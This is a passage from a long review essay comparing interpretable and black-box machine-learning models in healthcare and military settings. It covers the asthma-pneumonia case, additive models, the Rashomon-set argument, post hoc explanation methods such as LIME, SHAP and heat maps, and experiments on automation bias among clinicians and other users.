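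They did so because of a rule that another program had found in the records. That program was less accurate than the networks, but it produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthma patients the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

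The networks had learned from similar records, so the team assumed that they contained the same asthma pattern. Nobody demonstrated this, although retellings, including London's, often attribute the finding to the neural network. The team knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but worried about patterns they had not found. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and nobody would have known to correct it. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see and change the weight.

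### How an additive model works

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia data sets with a newer kind of interpretable model. In an additive model, each feature of the patient makes a separate contribution to the prediction:

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The x's are the patient's features, such as age and temperature. The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 if not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death, p. The constant b sets the average risk. Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that gives the points to add or subtract for each value of a feature. The function g converts p to a scale on which the points can be added, here the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

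The curve for age, for example, is flat at about −0.27 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70, and reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. An average risk of 10% corresponds to −2.2 on the log-odds scale. If everything else about a patient is average, being 86 raises the total to −1.85, a risk of about 14%, while being 40 lowers it to −2.47, or about 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would by itself raise the risk from 10% to about 23%.

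The curves can take any shape. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) describes a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine, which builds each curve from many small decision trees. One curve shows that the risk of death in intensive care is high when blood oxygenation is low, and low when it is near the top of the scale. Nobody could follow the thousands of steps that produced this curve, but a doctor can look at the curve, which is all the model uses to convert blood oxygenation into risk.

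A purely additive model cannot represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Caruana and colleagues therefore let the program add a few terms for pairs of features, each of which a doctor can read as a coloured grid. The grid for age and cancer showed that risk was highest for the youngest patients among those with cancer, but rose with age among patients without cancer.

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. The researchers kept 4,352 patients for testing. They also predicted readmission within 30 days at a large hospital, building the models on about 196,000 patients from 2011 and 2012 and testing them on about 101,000 from 2013. The AUCs were as follows.

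| Model | Interpretable? | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 AUC on the same pneumonia data, so they were roughly as accurate as the additive model with pairs. Part of the additive model's improvement over logistic regression came from its curves. The logistic model used age bands and other ranges chosen by doctors, and when the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

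The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, and this time it was visible as a downward step on a graph. The graphs also showed two patterns that the 1990s project had missed: lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early and aggressive care explained these patterns too. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

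These graphs have limits. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, more than anyone would read, so the researchers showed only the six largest for each of three patients. That helps a doctor with one patient, but an odd pattern could go unnoticed among the rest. The meaning of a term also depends on what else is in the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) explains that if the pneumonia model were retrained with another feature highly correlated with asthma, the asthma term would probably reverse and raise the predicted risk.

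### Was the rule wrong?

London argues that the rule was correct about patients who received the usual hospital care, among whom those with asthma did die less often. The hospital wanted to know who would be in danger without that care, and the records held almost no evidence about this because few asthma patients had gone without it. On this reading, the problem would have been using a model that predicts deaths under normal treatment to decide who gets treatment, not the model's opacity.

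Caruana largely agrees. In 2017 he wrote that the pattern would make an insurer's forecasts more accurate but is wrong for deciding whom to admit. Caruana (2022) repeated the point in a talk, calling the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use. They still disagree about how a hospital would discover that its model is wrong for its purpose. London relies on people to ask what the data can answer before they use a model. The 1990s team included doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma, yet they raised the problem only after the rule appeared on a printout, and nobody raised chest pain until they saw it in the additive model. This is good evidence that being able to read the model helps, at least when its developers are the ones reading. Experiments with users address whether busy doctors would notice such a pattern.

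Inspecting the model did not reveal the correct value for the asthma term, however. Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Setting it to zero treats asthma as having no effect on risk, but doctors believe asthma increases it, and the records cannot show by how much. Measuring accuracy on a test set cannot validate the new term either. Asthma patients in the test set also received intensive care and survived, so a model with a safer asthma term would probably score slightly worse.

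### Rudin's claim that no trade-off is necessary

Caruana and colleagues open their paper by saying that developers must often trade accuracy for intelligibility. In a 2019 journal paper, Rudin calls the belief in a *necessary* trade-off a myth. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table in which each column is a laboratory result or a diagnosis. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well on such data once developers have prepared the features properly. She also objects that DARPA illustrated the trade-off with a chart that was not based on data.

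An algorithm applied to criminal records from Florida produced a three-rule model that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret. The model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

Rudin also expects developers to improve a model more over repeated attempts when they can see its mistakes, and the discovery about heart rates is a small example. This is a reason to expect more from interpretable models in a long project than in a contest on a fixed data set, but that expectation is hard to test because nearly all published comparisons are such contests.

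### The Rashomon set

Her theoretical argument concerns how many good models exist for a given set of data. Let F be all the models a developer might consider, L(f) the error of model f on the data, and f* the model with the lowest error. For a small tolerance θ, the Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

The Rashomon set contains every model whose error rate is within a chosen margin, θ, of the best model's. If the best error rate is 20% and θ = 0.01, the set contains every model with an error rate of 21% or less. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in 2001. Rudin argues that if this set is large, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

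*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which the set of good models, called the Rashomon set, must include a simple one. This holds if every complex model has a simple model close to it, in the sense that their errors differ little, and the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of that size. If no simple model comes close to the complex ones, a large Rashomon set does not guarantee a good simple model.

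In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute the often large sets of nearly equally accurate models for medical and criminal justice data to noise, meaning outcomes that the recorded features cannot predict. If each yes-or-no label has a probability ρ of being wrong, a model with a true error rate of e will appear to have an error rate of e + ρ(1 − 2e). When a fifth of the labels are wrong, a model with a true error rate of 5% appears to have one of 23%, and a model with 10% appears to have 26%. The noise shrinks the gap between the models from five percentage points to three and makes both measured error rates vary more from sample to sample.

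According to this argument, the extra variation makes a complex model that fits its training data well do worse on new data. A developer who tests the model on new data notices the drop and switches to a simpler class of models, such as decision trees with fewer levels. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models perform almost as well as the best one, so a model that is both good and simple is easier to find.

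The result holds only if the errors in the labels are random, the sample is small enough for the noise to matter, and the developer responds by simplifying the model. Even then, a good simple model is more likely but not guaranteed for a particular data set, and a mathematically simple model may still be hard for a doctor to read. The result does not cover the asthma problem, because intensive care changed one group's outcomes in one direction. This is bias rather than random noise, and both simple and complex models will learn it.

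### Recent tests on tables of data

The size of the measured loss depends heavily on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) predicted visits for asthma attacks among children in coastal Virginia. A neural network explained between 62% and 65% of the variation in visits (R²). A generalised linear model with the same features had an R² 58% lower and an average error 44% larger. This is a severe loss, but a linear model is close to the weakest interpretable option, since it can't capture curved relationships or interactions between features unless someone adds them by hand. The researchers treated the network as a benchmark that could guide them towards better simple models.

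Kidney transplantation provides a stronger test. In the United States, organisations offer each deceased donor's kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates during this process, and nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. An organisation may depart from this order to find a recipient quickly for a hard-to-place kidney, but this is unfair to the patients it skips. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) built models to estimate the probability p that one of the first 100 offers will succeed.

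The researchers assigned a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to needlessly moving an easy one. If p is the probability that a kidney is easy to place, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping it in order and 0.5p for moving it, so a kidney should leave the order when p is below two thirds. The interpretable models were a decision tree and a list of 80 rules that a program had extracted from a random forest. Under one rule, for example, a kidney with a poor quality score and marked scarring should leave the order. A rule could decide a case only if its whole 99% confidence interval for p was on one side of two thirds. When neither the tree nor the rules could decide, or when they conflicted, the case went to XGBoost, a black box that adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

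The rules handled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys, and XGBoost handled the rest. Their combined accuracy was 0.802, against 0.815 for XGBoost alone, and the average cost was 9.1% higher. The extra cost works out to about 10% on the cases the rules handled, and most of it came from a small group of kidneys.

| Who decided | Share of kidneys | Accuracy of the rules | Accuracy of XGBoost | Extra cost of the rules |
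| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree and rule list agreed | 79.4% | 0.849 | 0.853 | 4.8% |
| Tree only | 7.8% | 0.565 | 0.658 | 28.0% |
| Rule list only | 6.4% | 0.606 | 0.653 | 20.0% |
| Neither, or they conflicted | 6.5% | – | 0.704 | – |

If XGBoost also handled the cases that only one method could decide, the overall extra cost would fall to about 3%, and people could still read the rules behind four in five decisions. A hospital could therefore use an interpretable model for some patients and a black-box model for others.

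Still, among 2,738 better-quality kidneys that the system had discarded, the rules would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement, while XGBoost would have flagged 2,079. Flagging 159 fewer kidneys is the kind of harm London had in mind, although a flag does not guarantee a transplant.

However, the rules also revealed a possible fault in the data. Pollack and colleagues had a language model compare 113 of the rules with the medical literature, and it proposed reversing eight of them. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury. Surgeons had often refused kidneys from such donors, so the models learned that these kidneys are hard to place, but recent studies suggest that many of them work well. Doctors have not yet checked the proposals. If the proposals are right, XGBoost is more accurate partly because it better predicts refusals that surgeons should stop making.

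Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, started from a score that nurses at three Johns Hopkins hospitals already used to predict falls. They kept its items and used an optimisation method to assign new points, requiring that a more serious finding never earn fewer points than a milder one in the same category. The old score had an AUC of 0.86. The new one reached 0.90, or 0.91 with extra information from the patient's record. XGBoost reached 0.93 without that information and 0.94 with it.

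These AUCs measure how well the models predict nurses' behaviour, not falls. Patients fell in fewer than 1% of the roughly 54,000 admissions, and nurses take precautions with those who seem likely to fall, so the researchers counted patients as high-risk if they had received many intensive precautions. As a result, a fall in the six months before admission, which was worth 5 points in the old score, is worth 0 in the new one. A nurse would question that at once, as the doctors questioned the asthma rule, but the same flaw would be harder to find in XGBoost.

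The published counts also allow a check against actual falls. The old score put 183 of the 498 admissions with a fall in its high-risk category, and the new score with extra information put 249 there. But the new score also raised the number of high-risk admissions without a fall from 7,115 to 12,922, so the share of high-risk admissions with a fall dropped from 2.5% to 1.9%. The researchers call their score more robust than XGBoost, meaning that its weights changed less when they altered the definition of high risk, but they did not show that its accuracy declined less.

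### A black box with explanations added

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested the practice of keeping a black box and explaining it afterwards, an alternative to Rudin's approach. They used 13 public data sets, including ones on breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease, and four kinds of black box. One of their explanation methods was SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from each feature. They averaged these contributions into one curve per feature and added the curves up, as a person reading the graphs might. If the explanation is good, the sum should be close to the black box's predictions.

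On the data sets with a yes-or-no outcome, the black boxes averaged an AUC of 0.917. An additive model built directly from the data reached 0.900, the predictor rebuilt from SHAP 0.895, and a linear model 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that their results count somewhat against Rudin's view but do not settle the question. The additive model, which is interpretable, was less accurate than the black boxes, and the SHAP explanations contained nearly as much information about the outcome as it did.

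The comparison is less favourable to black boxes than it looks. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, which Caruana and colleagues had found useful, so a better interpretable competitor was available. More importantly, an additive model's graphs show its whole calculation, while an explanation that gives each feature its own curve cannot show the combinations of features that give the black box its advantage. The reader sees roughly what the additive model would have shown. When the black box departs from this, which is where its extra accuracy lies, the reader cannot tell from the explanation whether the departure is a real discovery or an error. Such departures are not rare, since rebuilt SHAP predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs.

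### Images

An additive model is of little use for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The theory about noise also gives less reason to expect interpretable models to match black boxes here, since a picture of a husky nearly always has the right label. Interpretable models for images therefore usually keep a deep network for the first stage and restrict the later stages.

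Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built an interpretable image classifier in *This Looks Like That*. Their network converts each region of an image into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists, called prototypes, each taken from a patch of a training image. The final score is a weighted sum of the similarities. A user can see, for example, that the network identified a bird as a certain sparrow because its head resembled the head in one training image and its wing resembled the wing in another. On photographs of 200 bird species, switching from an ordinary network to one with prototypes reduced accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, and combining several prototype networks matched the accuracy of some of the best black-box models of the time.

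The user still has to trust the network's measure of similarity. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) found in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that barely visible changes to an image, including ordinary compression, could alter which patches the network treated as similar. A prototype network's last steps are therefore interpretable, but they depend on opaque first steps, much like those of the text-selection method of 2016.

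Two models that estimate breast cancer risk from mammograms can be compared directly. Mirai, a black box from Barzilay's group at MIT, estimates a woman's five-year risk. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part of Mirai that processes the images and replaces the rest with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. It finds the places where they differ most and bases the risk on those differences, so a radiologist can see which area produced the score.

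The researchers used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients. AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 against 0.71 for cancer within five years. AsymMirai reached 0.92 for three-year risk among patients for whom it kept highlighting the same tissue, but there were only 183 of them. The loss of 0.05 is statistically significant and larger than in most of the comparisons on tabular data. Rudin helped develop both AsymMirai and the prototype network, so the interpretable model's developers did not lack expertise. AsymMirai recovered much of Mirai's performance with the simple idea of asymmetry, but a screening programme that chose it over Mirai would rank more women wrongly.

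### Free text

Interpretable models can compete with black-box models at sorting text into a few categories. In *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training*, Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) used a language model to help learn a weight for each word or short phrase. The result was a table of phrases and weights that anyone could add up, so they no longer needed the language model after training. On some tasks, such as judging whether a review was favourable, the table beat GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters.

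GPT-J dates from 2021 and is far weaker than current models. Adding up phrases also fails when a phrase's meaning depends on distant text, for example when a report mentions cancer and a later sentence attributes it to the patient's mother. No published interpretable model appears to rival a large language model at open-ended work, such as summarising a patient's history or answering a doctor's question about it.

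A hospital can avoid part of the problem by using a language model to extract facts from the notes, such as whether the patient lives alone, and a points score to calculate the risk from those facts. The extraction remains opaque, but a nurse can check each fact against the notes, which is much easier than checking a prediction about next month.

### Military tasks

No armed force appears to have published a comparison of an interpretable model and a black box on the same operational data. The civilian results suggest that a good additive model might lose very little accuracy when predicting vehicle breakdowns from maintenance records, because those records are tabular. Identifying vehicles in aerial images is more like reading mammograms, so the loss of accuracy there could be larger.

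Even that inference is uncertain, because the tests on tabular hospital data drew their test patients from the same hospitals or registries as their training patients. The strictest of them, on readmission, used test patients from only a year later. None of the tests shows whether interpretable or black-box models lose more accuracy when the setting changes, and for an army that may matter more than a difference of 0.03 in AUC on data from the same source as the training data.

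## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

A hospital that chooses a black box for its accuracy can add post hoc explanations in the hope that they help doctors catch the model's mistakes. This works only if the explanations describe the model accurately and doctors can tell from them when an output is wrong. Experiments have found problems with both. Explanations sometimes improve decisions a little, but they have seldom helped people recognise a bad model. In one series of experiments, people who could read the whole model were worse at correcting its largest errors than people who could not.

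### How post hoc explanations work

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) builds a simple imitation of the black box that should hold only near one case. Suppose a network gives a patient a 50% risk of readmission. The program makes many altered versions of her record, for example with a diagnosis deleted or a blood result raised, and runs the network on each of them. It then looks for a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that makes this quantity as small as possible:

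Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the network's output for an altered record z, and g(z) is the simple model's output for the same record. The factor π(z) is larger for records closer to the patient's own, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the list of features short. The simple model is called a surrogate, and its weights are the explanation.

SHAP takes the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among her features. The program fills in her feature values one at a time and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. A feature's share is its average change over all possible orders.

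Suppose a model predicts a 50% risk for patients who have both poor kidney function and ten or more medicines, and 10% for everyone else. Half of all patients have poor kidney function, half take ten or more medicines, and the two are unrelated. The average prediction is then 20%. Someone who knows only that a patient has poor kidney function would expect a prediction of 30%, halfway between 10% and 50%, as would someone who knows only that the patient takes ten or more medicines.

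| Order | Change from kidney function | Change from medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney function first | +10 points (20% to 30%) | +20 points (30% to 50%) |
| Medicines first | +20 points (30% to 50%) | +10 points (20% to 30%) |
| Average | +15 points | +15 points |

As always, the shares add up to the 30 points between 20% and 50%. But a doctor who sees "medicines: +15" may expect the prediction to fall to 35% if she cuts the list to nine medicines. It would actually fall to 10%, because the model responds only to the combination. She may also conclude that cutting the list would make the patient safer, which doesn't follow either. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes researchers' worry that clinicians will mistake what causes a model's output for a cause in the real world.

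For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions that most influenced the output. Some programs calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others cover one patch of the image at a time and record the effect. Both methods show only where the influential regions are, which was Rudin's complaint about the picture of the husky.

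### A surrogate with the right output and the wrong cause

A hypothetical hospital with 100 patients uses a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays from the word "portable" in the image, the shortcut in Rudin's example. Staff take portable machines to patients who are too ill to leave the ward, most of whom are on oxygen. The hospital wants explanations in clinical terms, so the developers fit a surrogate model to features from the patients' records, which do not include the type of X-ray machine.

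| | On oxygen | Not on oxygen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portable machine | 38 | 2 |
| Fixed machine | 2 | 58 |

The network flags the 40 patients in the top row. The surrogate's only rule is to flag anyone on oxygen, so it flags the 40 patients in the left column. The two agree on 96 of the 100 patients. A doctor who reads that the network flagged her patient because he is on oxygen will find this sensible, and the 96% agreement will reassure the hospital. If the hospital then buys portable machines for every ward, the network will flag everyone.

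The same can happen whenever a surrogate's features are correlated with what the model uses. Agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the model's is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model used.

### Tests of faithfulness and stability

One way to test faithfulness is to explain an untrained network. If its heat map looks as convincing as a trained network's, the map's appearance cannot be evidence of what the trained network learned. Even Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, acknowledge that Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues also found that explanations may fail to reveal a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, the fault a hospital would most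 want them to reveal.

Stability is a different property. If two patients are nearly identical and the model gives them nearly the same prediction, their explanations should be similar too. The year after Jaakkola warned against relying on a black box alone, he helped to test whether explanations meet this condition. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, examined seven methods, including LIME, SHAP and several kinds of heat map. They measured instability with the ratio

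L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ close to x

E(x) is the list of weights in the explanation of case x, and the double bars denote distance. If two records are 0.1 apart and their explanations are 2 apart, the ratio is 20. No particular value counts as a pass, so the researchers used the ratio to compare methods.

LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a simple linear classifier. For a small neural network, their explanations varied considerably between neighbouring points, and the two methods often gave conflicting explanations. The researchers then added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence barely changed, but the explanations did, sometimes dramatically. They also searched for the small alteration to a photograph of a dog that would change the heat map most. People could hardly tell the two photographs apart, and the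 network labelled both "bull mastiff" with almost the same probability, 0.7308 and 0.7307, yet the heat maps were very different.

The dog example is a worst case that the researchers searched for, so it is weak evidence of how often a radiologist would see an explanation change this way. The digit examples are more worrying because ordinary noise was enough to change the explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also raise a problem with their own test. If a model relies partly on background noise, a faithful explanation should include that noise and will then be unstable. An engineer debugging the model would want that explanation, but a doctor trying to learn about the disease would not.

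Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that tools that used heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease on chest X-rays. When a heat map marks the wrong area, it may misrepresent the network, or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Researchers cannot determine which from this comparison, and neither can a doctor from one patient's scan. Yet some clinics already use heat maps for quality assurance.

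### The case against explanations and the reply

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Science, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not require explanations for medical black boxes. They do not object to interpretable models, but they think post hoc explanations give users a false sense of understanding, which they call "ersatz understanding". People also turn partial reasons into stories that fit what they already believe, so a plausible explanation may make a doctor overconfident.

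Babic and colleagues add that post hoc explanations can confuse investigators after a mistake. A modern system may have several opaque components, and the investigator would have to combine a partial explanation of each. Legally requiring such explanations could also harm patients by keeping models off the market if they are too complex for a simple surrogate to imitate. They would rather regulators demand clinical trials. They would also let users change the inputs and see how the output changes, which provides some insight without a surrogate. When a hospital is rationing something scarce, such as dialysis machines, they would prefer an interpretable model even if it is somewhat less accurate.

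Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a similar case the same year in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. According to Hatherley and colleagues, one of the paper's objections rests on the distinction between explaining an output and justifying it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also drew this distinction in their reply to London.

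In a later paper, published in the Hastings Center Report in 2026, Hatherley and colleagues nevertheless defend post hoc explanations. They accept that these explanations only approximate the model but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached their judgements. Hatherley and colleagues propose judging an explanation by what its users can do with it. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, for example, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. In another, by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the black box's output, and more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

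The reply is right that a false description can be useful, but less convincing when it excuses biased explanations because human ones are biased too. A doctor can question a colleague further and learn over the years when his reasons are unreliable, but she can do neither with a heat map that changes for no visible reason. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which explanations increased automation bias in some cases. In another, teams of people and AI performed worse with explanations than without them, and in a third, explanations with no content produced about as much trust as real ones. Whether an approximate explanation helps therefore has to be tested for each kind of explanation and each group of users.

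### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The largest of the clinical experiments described here tested explanations on models that the researchers had deliberately made faulty. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states to two groups. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

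Participants first assessed two vignettes without AI, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six more, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. One group of 231 saw only the predictions, and the other group of 226 also saw heat maps.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
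| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Some of the heat maps should have been easy to reject. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that rated any patient aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, although pneumonia occurs only in the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

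With the biased models, heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may help somewhat or do slight harm. At the usual level of confidence, they did not fully restore accuracy, which remained at least 4.9 points below the baseline. With the standard model, the 1.5-point advantage of heat maps is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

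The radiologists in Senoner's experiment may have gained so much more because they read X-rays for a living and knew at once when a highlighted region was irrelevant. Most hospital doctors have less practice, and Jabbour, quoted by the University of Michigan, said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. The faults may also have differed. A radiologist can reject a single misplaced mark, but someone who sees three biased predictions is unlikely to work out that the model is really measuring age.

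### Readable models and unusual cases

If the problem with heat maps is that they are approximate, people should do better with a model they can read in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Ordinary Americans working online estimated the selling prices of flats in New York with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, which is about as interpretable as a model can be.

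In the first experiment, researchers randomly divided 1,250 people among five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features or eight, with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same rounded predictions on nearly all of the flats, so any difference in behaviour among the first four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

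People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than its users on ordinary flats.

The last flat was chosen to make the model err. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People with a model overestimated the price compared with people who had none, but those who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices one tenth as high.

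The other two experiments suggest that the weights gave people so much to read that they overlooked how unusual the flat was, which is the explanation Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour. In the third, 999 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the flat was unusual, and the difference between clear and opaque models almost disappeared.

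These results suggest that the lesson of the asthma rule may not carry over to the bedside. Caruana's colleagues found that rule because developers and doctors examined the model with no patient waiting. A nurse who adds up a points score at the bedside is more like the people pricing flats. She can check every step of the sum and still miss that her patient is an exception to the score. Readable models may therefore help most with errors that someone looks for before the model goes into use. At the bedside, a plain warning that the patient is unlike those in the training data might do more good than showing the weights.

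Clinicians know far more about disease than most people know about the New York property market, so they may be better at resisting a bad prediction, but the 2023 experiment gives little reason to be confident that they would. Asking users to commit to their own answer first is easy, and Hatherley and colleagues recommend it. They also recommend forced delays of, say, 30 seconds, though a busy emergency department may not have that long for every alert.

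### Effort and confidence

More recent work examines how hard people think when they have AI advice, rather than the content of explanations. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people judged claims with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated their own judgement rather than distrusted the AI. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident.

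Those two findings are compatible, because the same person can put too little effort into some decisions and hold too firmly to their own judgment in others. The best policy Agarwal and colleagues found was to let the AI decide the cases in which it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's full prediction. Pollack and colleagues used a similar division for kidneys, but sent the difficult cases to a second model instead of a person.

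The policy depends on the AI being right when it is confident. A model that has learned to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia may be very confident that an 85-year-old has it, and under this policy no person would review her case. A hospital would need to measure error rates among the confident predictions, separately for groups such as the very old, before it accepted any of them without review.

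### DARPA's programme and national-security experiments

DARPA planned its explainability programme in 2015 and funded research under it from 2017 to 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that its goal was to enable end users to understand, trust and manage AI systems. The intended users included intelligence analysts who receive recommendations about which activity to investigate, and operators who must decide when to send an autonomous system on a mission. Gunning and Aha divide the work in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* into building more explainable models, designing ways to present explanations, and studying the psychology of effective explanations.

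About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, some 1,900 of them under supervision. They preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that did not. DARPA also concluded that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but that the mental effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse. One team compared explanations that showed which inputs a system gave most weight to, explanations that showed the rewards it predicted, both together, and neither. Some combinations had real strengths, but none was clearly the best.

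Another team let people give a self-driving system written advice, so it could use knowledge missing from its training. The advice made the driving safer and increased trust much more than explanations alone had. This may be the more useful result for a military buyer, because a crew that notices a fault can act on it.

Preference and trust are poor measures of success, because a user who trusts a faulty system more is worse off. The finding about wrong outputs is more relevant, and it is more hopeful than the result of the experiment with biased medical models. The results may differ because DARPA's teams often built their explanations for a particular task, while the clinicians received a standard kind of heat map. But good results with laboratory volunteers and driving simulators may not carry over to analysts on a night shift or to targeting decisions.

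Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in national-security scenarios, without giving participants explanations. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to do an identification task with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. People's use of the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task and on whether the algorithm or analyst was described as highly competent.

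The researchers could randomly assign the descriptions but not people's background in AI. People who know more about AI probably also differ in education, age and interest in technology, any of which could explain part of the curve. Still, people with a little knowledge of AI showed more automation bias than those with none, which is a warning for armies that plan to give every soldier an hour's introduction to it.

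A later study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the comparison suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military at present. The role of training is also uncertain because cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they are young, selected for ability and used to answering for their decisions. A stronger test would train a randomly chosen half of a unit and then give all its members some wrong recommendations.

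### From vignettes to wards and operations

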